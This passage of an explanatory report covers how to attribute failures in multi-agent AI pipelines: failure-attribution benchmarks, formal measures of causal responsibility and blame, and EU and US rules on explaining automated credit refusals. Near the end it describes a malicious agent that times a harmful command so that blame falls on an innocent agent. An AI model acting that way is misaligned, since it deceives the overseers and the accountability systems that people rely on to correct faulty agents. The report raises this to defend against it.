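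Barrak tried eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 263 exam questions, that makes 2,104 runs. The study gives repairs and harm as percentages of all runs on these questions, which makes repairs look rarer than they were, because most runs had nothing to repair. Converted into counts, the figures add up exactly to the final number of wrong answers:

| Agent | Wrong answers received | Repaired | Correct answers received | Spoiled | Wrong answers passed on |
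|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | – | – | – | 377 |
| Executor | 377 | 101 (27%) | 1,727 | 11 (0.6%) | 287 |
| Critic | 287 | 78 (27%) | 1,817 | 19 (1.0%) | 228 |

Later agents fixed roughly one mistake in four and rarely spoiled a correct answer. Barrak concludes that Gemini is a weak corrector because as executor it fixed only ten mistakes, while Claude fixed 79. But Gemini was never the executor when GPT-4o was the planner. GPT-4o was wrong in 40 percent of its turns as planner, so Gemini had fewer mistakes to correct.

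Barrak's rule assigns blame to the earliest agent whose mistake survived to the end. It attributes at least 198 of the 228 final errors to the planner and only 19 to the critic, which are the answers the critic itself made wrong. The critic also let 209 wrong answers through, but the rule counts none of these against it. The finding that most failures begin with the planner is therefore partly a result of the rule, although the planner did make most of the mistakes. Plans also mattered in a study of 10,000 runs cited in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, where a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan.

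Newer models would probably make fewer of these errors. Barrak acknowledges that the approach also requires the right answer to every question. Lenders usually don't have those answers.

### Errors that are a hundred steps old

Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested attribution on much longer runs. Their benchmark has 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps each, from programming, travel planning, everyday service tasks and web browsing. In half of these runs, at least 48 steps follow the original error, and in 28 percent, more than 100 do.

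One of these runs is a real case like the hotel example. An agent recorded nightly prices as the total for two nights. Later checks fixed a different mistake, in the budget for food and activities, but left the lodging total unchanged. An investigator reading backward from the end would reach the corrected budget long before the price that caused the failure.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the all-at-once method found the exact step in 8 percent of runs, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues' method found it in 24 percent. Their method summarises the log in segments, picks out suspicious steps, and retrieves the original text of those steps together with the instructions the agent had received. The model can then check whether the instructions already contained the error, in which case the agent that gave them is responsible. On a sample of 200 runs, their method found the exact step in 30 percent with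 GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5 percent with Kimi K3, so a stronger model helps somewhat.

The method named the right agent in 51 percent of all runs. Always naming the agent most often at fault in each group of tasks would have been right 40 percent of the time, so the method did only 11 percentage points better. Figures for agents, including the 82 percent for Opus 5, are hard to judge without such a baseline.

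Length probably doesn't fully explain the low scores. Five older methods found the step in 30 to 36 percent of Who&When runs with the same model, compared with 3 to 13 percent here, but the tasks and agents also differed.

### Is there a single right answer?

These scores count an answer as wrong if it differs from the experts' label. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) question whether one label is enough. For their benchmark, MP-Bench, published in March, three specialists with at least five years of experience in AI each reviewed 289 failed runs separately. They marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure and wrote down what the agent should have done.

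All three experts marked only 16 percent of the steps that any of them marked. Two marked 28 percent, and only one marked the remaining 56 percent. Disagreement between pairs of experts reached about 60 percent. The experts disagreed, according to In and colleagues, because they had different ideas of how the task should have gone. In one example, an expert expects the agents to search the web first and blames the step where they began writing code. Another thinks starting with code was acceptable and blames a later step. The loan router presents the same difficulty, since whether it erred depends on how one thinks it should treat short files.

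The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so two of them might agree on the main error and differ over a minor one. The 60 percent therefore isn't the share of failures on which they reached opposite conclusions. Some marks may also have been mistakes, since the experts spent about half an hour on a long run and didn't discuss their answers.

But people also disagree when they must choose one step. In LongRCA Bench, pairs of annotators picked the same step 40 percent of the time and the same agent 66 percent of the time, and 38 percent of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts then settled the disputes, and the team discarded 60 of 1,200 runs, including those that remained ambiguous. A program that finds the official step in 24 percent of runs should arguably be compared with that 40 percent rather than with 100 percent.

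In and colleagues attribute the poor results of language models to the benchmarks rather than the models. They asked each model three times which steps were at fault, ranked the steps by how often the model named them, and compared that ranking with the experts' on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on long ones, while random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13. Combining models from different companies did slightly better, scoring up to 0.82 and 0.50.

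That shows the models were finding steps that experts also considered faulty, but limited ability may still have been part of the problem. On the long runs of Who&When, accuracy in identifying the faulty step rose from 7 percent at best with the original prompting methods to 36 percent with Opus 5, on the same labels. If the labels had been mostly a matter of taste, better models should not have matched them so much more often.

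Agreement also depends on the question asked. *Verifying the Verifiers* asked people to sort failures on a software benchmark into fixed categories, such as agent error or a defect in the task. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.93 out of 1. An AI investigator that could run the code and its tests reached 0.83. Weaker models consistently erred toward blaming the task for the agent's failure. An auditor may therefore get a dependable answer to "did the agents or the task cause this?" even when "which of the 150 steps caused this?" has several defensible answers.

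There may also be no agent at fault. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes a study of more than 1,600 traces, which found that poor coordination and poor system design do as much harm as individual models' errors. In the hotel example, the planner may have had to fill in a form with one box for "hotel price" and nowhere to write the number of nights. The log would still show that the planner wrote 120, but a better planner might have written the same number.

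## How should responsibility be divided among parts that acted together?

In the hotel example, the trip went over budget because the planner made a mistake and the checker missed it. An investigator who blames only one part leaves out the other. A developer deciding what to fix, or an insurer deciding who pays, may prefer a number for each part's share of responsibility.

The simplest method is the but-for test from law, under which a part caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without that part's action. The planner and the checker both count as causes under this test. But when causes are redundant, as when all three scoring models vote to refuse the loan, no part counts as a cause.

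Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, discuss a case with the same structure from the American Law Institute's summary of US liability law. Three people carelessly lean on a parked car at the top of a mountain. The force of any two is enough to send it over the edge, but the force of one is not. The but-for test would clear all three, so the owner of the wrecked car could recover nothing.

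### Causes that weren't necessary

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl fixed the test by letting the investigator first suppose that other facts were different. If model C had approved, model A's vote would have decided the outcome, so A's vote is a cause of the 3–0 refusal. The same reasoning applies to B and C.

This needs a restriction, which Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, explain with an example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Imagining that Billy didn't throw shows that Suzy's throw was a cause. But imagining that Suzy didn't throw would make Billy's throw a cause too, although that rock never touched the bottle. Halpern and Pearl's definition therefore has three conditions:

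1. The candidate cause and the outcome both happened.
2. Under some imagined change to other facts, the outcome depends on the candidate. With the candidate in place, the outcome must still occur even if the investigator holds any of the steps in between at what really happened.
3. The candidate contains nothing superfluous. ("Suzy threw and sneezed" is not a cause.)

Billy's throw fails the second condition. If Suzy hadn't thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Billy's throw. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and if the investigator holds that fact fixed while still supposing that Suzy didn't throw, the bottle survives even though Billy throws.

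Suppose a payment system has two fraud checks, and the faster one blocks a payment that the slower one would have blocked a second later. Only the faster check caused the block. To reach that conclusion, the investigator's causal model has to include which check actually stopped the payment. If the model includes only which checks flagged the payment, both would be causes.

### Degree of responsibility

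Under this definition, something either is a cause or isn't. Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility:

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the part becomes decisive. A part that isn't a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before one voter's switch would change the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. In a majority vote, k is the number of votes the winning side had beyond the majority it needed.

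The Shapley value gives a third answer: each model's share is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which it tips the vote. Let v(S) be 1 if the refusals in S would be enough to refuse the loan while every other model approved, and 0 otherwise. At 3–0, the second model to join always tips the vote, and each model is second in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the responsibility. At 2–1, with A and B refusing, whichever of those two joins later tips the vote, so each gets half.

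| Vote | Who | But-for | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 to refuse | A, B and C, each | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2–1 to refuse | A and B, each | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2–1 to refuse | C, which approved | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Election won 11–0 | Each winning voter | 0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| Election won 6–5 | Each winning voter | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |

The but-for result is useful for repairs because it tells a developer that, at 3–0, retraining only model A will leave the refusal in place. The degree of responsibility measures how close a part came to being decisive. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to check fault tolerance, because a part with a degree of 1 can change the outcome on its own. The Shapley values are the natural choice for dividing a bill because, of the three measures, only they add up to 1 in both votes. The degrees of responsibility add up to 1½ at 3–0 and to 2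 at 2–1.

The degree of responsibility can also ignore how much power a part has. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes one voter with 1,000 votes and another with a single vote. If the large voter can't split its votes, the small voter never matters and gets 0 by either method. If the large voter can split them 500–500, that one change makes the single vote decisive, so the small voter has a degree of 1/2. An ensemble with very unequal model weights could produce equally odd results.

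The Shapley value works less well when Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Either throw would have been enough to break it, so a calculation based only on who threw gives each of them half the responsibility, although only Suzy's rock hit.

### Do the Shapley axioms suit AI components?

Ferey and Dehez argue that the four conditions behind the Shapley value suit the division of damages. For instance, the payments should add up to exactly the victim's loss, and a party that contributed nothing should pay nothing. The fourth condition, additivity, means that if polluters destroy two fish farms, each polluter pays the same total whether a court divides the losses separately or together. With AI components, the results also depend on choices that these conditions don't determine.

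The division depends partly on the baseline, which defines what it means for a component to be absent. In the hotel example, if absence means that the agent does its job correctly, the overspending requires both the planner's mistake and the checker's, so each gets 1/2, and the executor and the booking agent get 0. If absence means that the agent is removed and the rest carry on, the trip and its bill require the planner, the executor and the booking agent, so each of them gets 1/3. The booking agent would book the trip even without the checker, so the checker counts as contributing nothing and gets 0.

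The shares of responsibility for a vote also depend on the baseline. The figures in the table assume that an absent model approves. If it abstains instead, and a tie counts as approval, the 2–1 refusal gives A and B 2/3 each and C −1/3. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses negative values in a reward scheme for language-model agents to penalise those that make the result worse. In the loan example, C's share is negative because it voted against the refusal, but a court is unlikely to treat that as a reason to award C's supplier a third of the damages.

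The Shapley value also does not reflect the order of events in a pipeline. It averages over every order of joining, including impossible ones in which the checker approves a plan before the planner has written it. It therefore gives the planner and the checker the same share whenever both mistakes were necessary. One could argue that the checker deserves a larger share because it could have opened the hotel's page, or that the planner does because its mistake came first.

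The division of responsibility can depend on whether identical copies count as one part or several. Suppose one supplier provides two copies of a model, another supplier provides a different model, and all three vote to refuse a loan. If every model counts separately, each bears 1/3 of the responsibility, so the first supplier bears 2/3. But because the copies always vote alike, they could instead count as one part with two votes. Two votes are enough to refuse the loan, so the first supplier would bear all the responsibility and the second none.

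The number of parts also affects the shares even when no part is a copy of another. In the refused loan, five things were each necessary: the router's choice, the misreading, A's vote, B's vote, and the rule that counted votes instead of averaging scores. If these five are the players, each gets 1/5, so the AI vendor gets 2/5 and the credit-data firm gets 3/5. Each company gets 1/2 if the two companies are the players instead.

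The cost of the calculation, which doubles with every added component, is even higher for agents. Because their outputs vary, an investigator would have to run each subset several times, and 20 runs for each of the 1,024 subsets of ten agents makes 20,480 runs. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) points out another difficulty: in long tasks, an agent often can't observe the eventual payoff of its contribution right away. The degree of responsibility doesn't avoid the problem of cost. According to Chockler and Halpern, even deciding whether one event caused another is NP-complete when every variable has two possible values. (Simple votes are an exception, since a formula gives the answer.)

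### Responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility, which depends on what happened, from blame, which depends on what someone had reason to expect beforehand. In one of their examples, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thought the bullet was equally likely to be in any rifle, each marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10.

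The degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility over the situations s that the person considered possible:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_s \Pr(s) \times \text{responsibility in } s$$

Suppose the AI vendor in the loan case believed that sending a short file to the cheaper reader had a 1 percent chance of causing a wrong refusal. Once the refusal has happened, the router's choice has a degree of responsibility of 1, but the vendor's degree of blame is 0.01. If an ordinary test on scanned payslips would have shown a 20 percent chance, the applicant's lawyer could argue that the vendor's degree of blame should be 0.2.

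The degree of blame therefore depends on whose knowledge goes into the formula. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given what the doctor believed, but high given what the medical literature would have taught them. A scoring model arguably has no beliefs to put into this formula, so it makes more sense to calculate blame for the people who built, chose or deployed it.

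The formula also leaves out intentions and the alternatives someone had, and Chockler and Halpern accept that moral judgement needs both. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes later work by Halpern and others on degrees of blameworthiness. One version divides a group's blameworthiness among its members by Shapley value.

### Agents that decide many times

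Agents that work together for a long time can do badly without making any single identifiable mistake. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) measure how far a team's expected performance falls short of the best it could have achieved, and divide that shortfall among the agents as blame. They argue that an agent shouldn't get more blame for changing its behaviour in a way that improves the result when the others don't change theirs. Dividing blame by the Shapley value can violate this condition.

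In an invented example, a writing agent produces careless drafts, and an editing agent can either polish the style or check the facts. The table gives the quality of the finished article out of 10.

| | Careful draft | Careless draft |
|---|---|---|
| Editor polishes the style | 10 | 0 |
| Editor checks the facts | 4 | 2 |

If the editor polishes the careless draft, the shortfall is 10, and the Shapley value assigns 9 to the writer and 1 to the editor. If the editor checks the facts instead, the shortfall drops to 8, but the writer's share is 5 and the editor's is 3. The editor's blame triples even though checking was the better choice. This is because the calculation also includes how each choice would have worked with a careful writer, and in that case polishing would have been ideal.

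Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this if it also divides the whole shortfall exactly, blames equal contributors equally and gives no blame to agents that contributed nothing. Their own method, average participation, assigns less blame in total and satisfies a weaker version of the condition.

They also simulated four agents that all made the wrong choice. When two of them had to change before the result improved, a version of the but-for test gave no blame to anyone. The Banzhaf index, a relative of the Shapley value that weights all subsets equally, handed out more blame than there was. (By its formula, each agent gets 3/8 of the shortfall, or 1½ times the shortfall in total.)

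Uncertainty about how agents behave makes unfair blame more likely. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a rule that no agent may get more blame because of the investigator's uncertainty. They name it after the jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. An investigator can satisfy the rule by calculating each agent's blame for every plausible behaviour of the team and using the lowest figure. In their simulations, a single best estimate typically blamed agents too much, while the cautious method never did but left more of the shortfall unassigned. An investigator who knows a rented model only from a few reruns would also have to choose between risking too much blame and leaving more of the shortfall unassigned.

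This work concerns average performance. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) instead addresses specific events in a sequence of decisions, which is closer to what a refused applicant asks about.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, also use the Shapley value for outcomes that depend partly on chance. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If the first car had braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and the second with probability 0.6. For each subset of cars, Mu and Najib keep what those cars did and assume that the others do whatever makes a crash least likely:

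| Cars that keep their actual choice | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only the first | 0.6 |
| Only the second | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

The first car's responsibility is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second car's is 0.24. They add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because there would have been a 12 percent chance of a crash even if both had braked. The first car has the larger share because its braking would have reduced the chance of a crash more than the second car's.

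That seems fair if nobody could control how well the cars brake. But if the second car had no working brakes at all, its responsibility would fall to 0 and the first car's would rise to 0.8. Whoever sent a car without brakes into the snow surely deserves some of the blame. A company that uses a nearly useless checking agent could benefit in the same way.

Additivity doesn't hold in general here either. If both cars brake, their responsibilities are 0.64 and 0.24 for getting through safely, and 0 for crashing. But both have 0 responsibility for the combined outcome "they crash or get through", because that was certain to happen.

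### A test on language-model agents

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, tested degrees of responsibility on groups of language-model agents that solve school mathematics problems together. In their system, agents sign every message and cite the earlier messages they acted on. After a failure, the software works in three steps:

1. It drops messages whose effects never reached the outcome, as with Billy's rock.
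2. It gives the remaining causes a degree of responsibility. An agent's grade is the highest that any of its messages receives, so splitting its output into more messages makes no difference.
3. It reruns the case without each supposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of the harm falls by a set amount.

The error of Du and Chen's system was about a third of that of language models acting as judges. Du and Chen also created a benchmark of incidents based on public records of robot accidents, and the system recovered exactly the responsibility they had built into the incidents. It assigned no blame for genuine accidents, while the language models always blamed someone.

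These results depend on good records and exact replay. With rented models, the reruns provide only statistical evidence, and the software can't detect influence that bypasses the recorded messages. Du and Chen also warn that the grades aren't shares and need not add up to 1, so an insurer could not use even a perfect result to decide how to split a payment.

### Using the Shapley value for damages

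Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, propose the Shapley value as a guide for courts when several parties cause harm one after another. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the harm that each party adds, and suppose that none of the later harm would have happened without the earlier acts. The parties then pay

$$x_1 = d_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}d_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}d_3, \qquad x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}d_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}d_3, \qquad x_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}d_3$$

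One formula splits responsibility for each new harm equally among everyone who has acted so far, and assigns no one responsibility for harm that came before their own act. It would fit an agent pipeline in which each error adds to the damage.

A judge who thinks one party behaved worse can use unequal weights. Ferey and Dehez show that an English court did the equivalent in 2001, in *Webb v Barclays Bank*. Mrs Webb, who had had polio as a child, fell on her employer's badly maintained forecourt, and a hospital then negligently advised her to have her leg amputated. The bank paid her £165,953 and claimed part of it back from the hospital trust. The court valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the further harm from the amputation at £112,008, and held the bank 25 percent responsible for the amputation:

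| | Bank | Hospital trust |
|---|---|---|
| Court's division (25 and 75 percent) | £81,947 | £84,006 |
| Equal weights | £109,949 | £56,004 |

Ferey and Dehez call a division of damages unobjectionable if no group of parties pays less than the harm it would have caused alone or more than the harm it added to what the others would have caused. When parties cause harm in sequence, every such division corresponds to some set of weights, so these two conditions limit the possible divisions but don't determine the weights.

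The limits are of little use for votes. In the 2–1 refusal, neither A nor B would have caused the harm alone, and each one's vote, added to the other's, caused all of it, so the limits allow any split between them, even 100 to 0. In a 3–0 refusal, the limits rule out every split. Any two models would have caused the refusal by themselves, so every pair would have to pay the full loss, and the payments would have to total 1½ times the loss. The Shapley value still gives 1/3 each, but that split falls outside the limits.

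Ferey and Dehez also concede that a fair division may not give the best incentives. With two parties, the best deterrent can be to charge the first for the whole loss and the second for everything it added. In the Webb case, that would come to £277,961, far more than the loss. The theorem of Triantafyllou and colleagues describes a similar conflict between dividing an exact total and rewarding better behaviour. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) applies the Shapley value to another kind of joint harm, the compensation that members of a price-fixing cartel owe. (How courts actually apportion fault is a separate question.)

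### Causation and fault

None of these methods turns a share of causation into a share of fault. The Shapley formula can use a judgement about fault as a weight, but it can't produce that judgement. In the Webb case, the £28,002 difference between the two divisions comes entirely from the judges' view that the hospital was "much more responsible" for the amputation.

In the refused loan, models A and B each have half the responsibility for the vote. But both may have scored an income of 2,400 euros correctly, in which case the fault lies with the reader, or with whoever chose it. Fault can also exist without causation. An employee who approves a refusal after four seconds has neglected a duty, even if the refusal was correct and a careful review would not have changed it. Du and Chen therefore report duty, breach, causation and harm separately, following the law of negligence.

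Du and Chen also describe how someone could exploit a purely causal measure. A malicious agent waits for an innocent agent's message and issues a harmful command only if that message arrives, citing it as the reason. The harm would not have happened without the message, so the innocent agent gets a degree of responsibility of 1, and an honest rerun confirms it. Their system finds an agent culpable only if the agent itself also broke a duty registered in the system, and people have to decide what those duties are.

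## What explanation is owed by law to the person affected?

Some duties to explain a decision apply whether or not anyone was at fault. European Union law gives people two rights to an explanation, one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and one in the AI Act. Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit. These rules all concern "decisions", but when systems from three companies contribute to a refusal, it isn't obvious which output is the decision.

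### Which output counts as the decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Article 15 also gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data.

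The leading case on what counts as a decision is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment, from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but said the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

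The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, nobody would owe the woman an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender, which had made one, generally wouldn't know how the score was calculated. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse loans in almost all cases. A score that a lender treats as one consideration among many might therefore not count as an automated decision.

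In the refused loan, the credit-data firm's three models voted and the lender acted on the result. If the lender nearly always follows the vote, the vote itself is a decision by the credit-data firm. The firm then owes the applicant an explanation, and it may run the vote only if one of the three exceptions applies. This would still be true if an employee confirmed each refusal in four seconds, because the vote was automated and complete before the employee saw it.

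The document reader's figure of 2,400 euros is harder to classify. It determined the outcome here, but reading a payslip doesn't usually lead to a refusal, and the figure is not an assessment of the applicant. A court would more likely treat it as personal data used in the decision, and that would help the applicant.

### What the explanation must contain

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. The agency then told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, so its explanation apparently didn't describe the assessment that led to the refusal.

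An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed that the agency disclose her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have had to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU, by contrast, held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how, however complex the system is. For a credit profile, it may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, a form of counterfactual explanation. The agency also had to explain how the real assessment had reached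 a different result from the one it sent her.

A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would reveal a business secret, but the CJEU ruled that such a blanket exclusion conflicts with the GDPR. The credit-data firm in the loan case could therefore withhold its model weights from the applicant if the authority agreed, but it would still have to give them to the authority.

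The judgment separates the right to an explanation from the right to see one's data. Anyone can ask a controller for the personal data it holds on them to check that the data are correct, whether or not the decision was automated. This right may be more useful to the refused applicant. A full explanation of the vote might run to pages, but a copy of the data would show an income of 2,400 euros, which the applicant could compare with the payslips.

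Articles 15 and 22 stand for now as the court interpreted them, but they could still change. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early draft by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change. The Council settled its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that talks with the other EU institutions were still to come. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

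### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Under the AI Act, a deployer must explain to the person affected by certain decisions the role of the AI system and "the main elements of the decision taken", according to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. This applies to decisions the deployer makes on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one for credit scoring, except those listed for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

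Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. AlgoSoc notes that the article's added value is questionable if the GDPR already contains one, but argues that it can still be useful. It is most clearly useful when a human really takes part in the decision. If a loan officer studies the vote along with the rest of the file and then refuses the loan, the decision isn't solely automated and the vote may not have been decisive, so the GDPR right may not apply. Article 86 still could, because it requires only that the decision be based on the system's output.

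Article 86 also puts the duty on the deployer, which in the loan case is the lender. A lender that rents its models may not know how they work, which is the problem the CJEU identified in the SCHUFA case. The lender would need contracts that require its suppliers to tell it.

The right in Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the main rules for Annex III systems, including the logging duties, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 86, and the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that it did not postpone the chapter containing that article.

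Two other provisions make Article 86 much weaker in practice. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so a lender could argue that no system is high-risk for the purposes of Article 86 until December 2027. Under the new Article 111, if a system was already on the market before that date, the Act applies to the companies that supply or use it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale before that date, so a lender that bought an unchanged 2026 scoring system in 2029 might never owe an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

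For combined systems, much will depend on what counts as a significant change. Companies often replace only one component. If the credit-data firm retrained model B or switched from voting to averaging, the result could change for many applicants, but the firm might still call it the same system.

BEUC, which represents consumer organisations in Europe, wants official guidelines on Article 86. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment should guide how the article is read, and that an explanation should let people detect breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. Article 86 mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so a lender could meet that wording without revealing that its reviewers spend four seconds on each case.

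### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific reasons, or that they have a right to ask for them. This applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons and doesn't allow vague ones, such as failing to reach a qualifying score. By the same logic, it would not be enough to tell an applicant that two of the lender's three models rejected the application.

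The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually considered, and that the lender may not leave out a principal one. If the lender combines a scoring system with human judgement, the reasons must come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. This rule works well when the parts act one after another, but it is less helpful when models vote, because an applicant can fail two of them for different reasons.

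Lenders also have some choice in how they pick the principal reasons from a score. The commentary accepts a comparison with applicants who only just passed, and also a comparison with all applicants. In this invented example, more points are better:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 40 |
| Repayment record | 30 | 40 | 60 |

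Compared with those who just passed, the applicant falls 15 points short on income and 10 on repayment record. Compared with everyone, the applicant falls 20 points short on income and 30 on repayment record, so the largest shortfall changes. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, so when a model uses dozens of factors, the choice of method can determine which ones a letter leaves out.

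The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, took the position in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that a lender can't excuse vague or inaccurate reasons by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. It also said that a lender can't just pick the nearest item from a standard checklist if that item doesn't describe the real reason. The circulars are guidance, which the Bureau can withdraw, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which contain no exception for models that are hard to explain.

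Under a second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses credit because of a credit agency's report must name the agency. It must also state that the agency did not make the decision and can't give the specific reasons for it. By contrast, the CJEU rejected much the same claim when SCHUFA made it.

California's privacy agency finalised broader rules on automated decisions in September 2025. Businesses already using automated technology for significant decisions, such as hiring, housing or lending, have until January 1, 2027 to comply. People can then ask about the logic of the technology and the outcome in their case. The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They also do little for borrowers, because the state's privacy statute exempts personal data covered by a federal financial privacy law, including most of what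 an applicant gives a lender.

### What could the lender's letter say?

The rules don't prescribe a text, so the lender has several options. Each of these statements is true of the refused loan, but they are not equally useful:

| Statement in the letter | What the applicant learns |
|---|---|
| "Two of three models voted to refuse." | How the lender decided, but not why |
| "Your income was too low." | The factor, but not that the figure was wrong |
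| "We recorded an income of 2,400 euros a month." | The error |
| "With an income of 2,900 euros, you would have got the loan." | That something is wrong, since the payslips show 2,900 |

The second statement shows how a true list of main factors can mislead. Income did drive the refusal, but an applicant who earns 2,900 euros will probably conclude that this is too little, and may look for a cheaper loan instead of contesting the decision. A US lender that gave only this reason could plausibly claim to have met its duty. An EU lender could argue the same, though the applicant can also use the right of access to demand the income figure the lender recorded.

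Income may not be the only principal reason either. In the earlier breakdown of the scores, income added most to model A's risk estimate, while the repayment record added most to model B's. A letter that mentions only income omits the main factor behind one of the two deciding votes. Naming both factors would be safer under either legal system.

A refusal is harder to explain when most models accept the income and most accept the repayment record (the doctrinal paradox). A letter listing both factors would be accurate in one sense, because each led one model to refuse. But the applicant would naturally take it to mean that the lender found both unsatisfactory, when a majority of the models had passed each one. The lender could avoid this by saying that an income of 2,500 euros, or no late payment, would have changed the result. This counterfactual is true, short and close to what the CJEU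 suggested. A careful lender could add that its models disagreed about the reasons, though none of these laws clearly requires it to.

The lender could probably also leave out how the file was routed. No rule described here expressly requires it to name the model that read the payslips, and the number of pages in a file isn't a reason for refusing credit in the ordinary sense. The applicant's best argument would be that the router's choice was part of the procedure "actually applied" and changed the result. But the CJEU doesn't want a description of every step, and a court might accept a letter that gives the recorded income without mentioning the router, since the applicant could correct the mistake either way.

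These rules don't prohibit an AI agent from writing the letter, but the lender remains responsible for its contents. In the loan case, the agent wrote the letter without the scores or the votes, and its explanation was partly right, but only by luck. If the agent had cited the applicant's debts as the reason, the letter would have been unlawful. To comply reliably, the lender would have to compute the reasons from the scoring models first and use the agent only to put them into words.

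### Usable reasons and actual reasons

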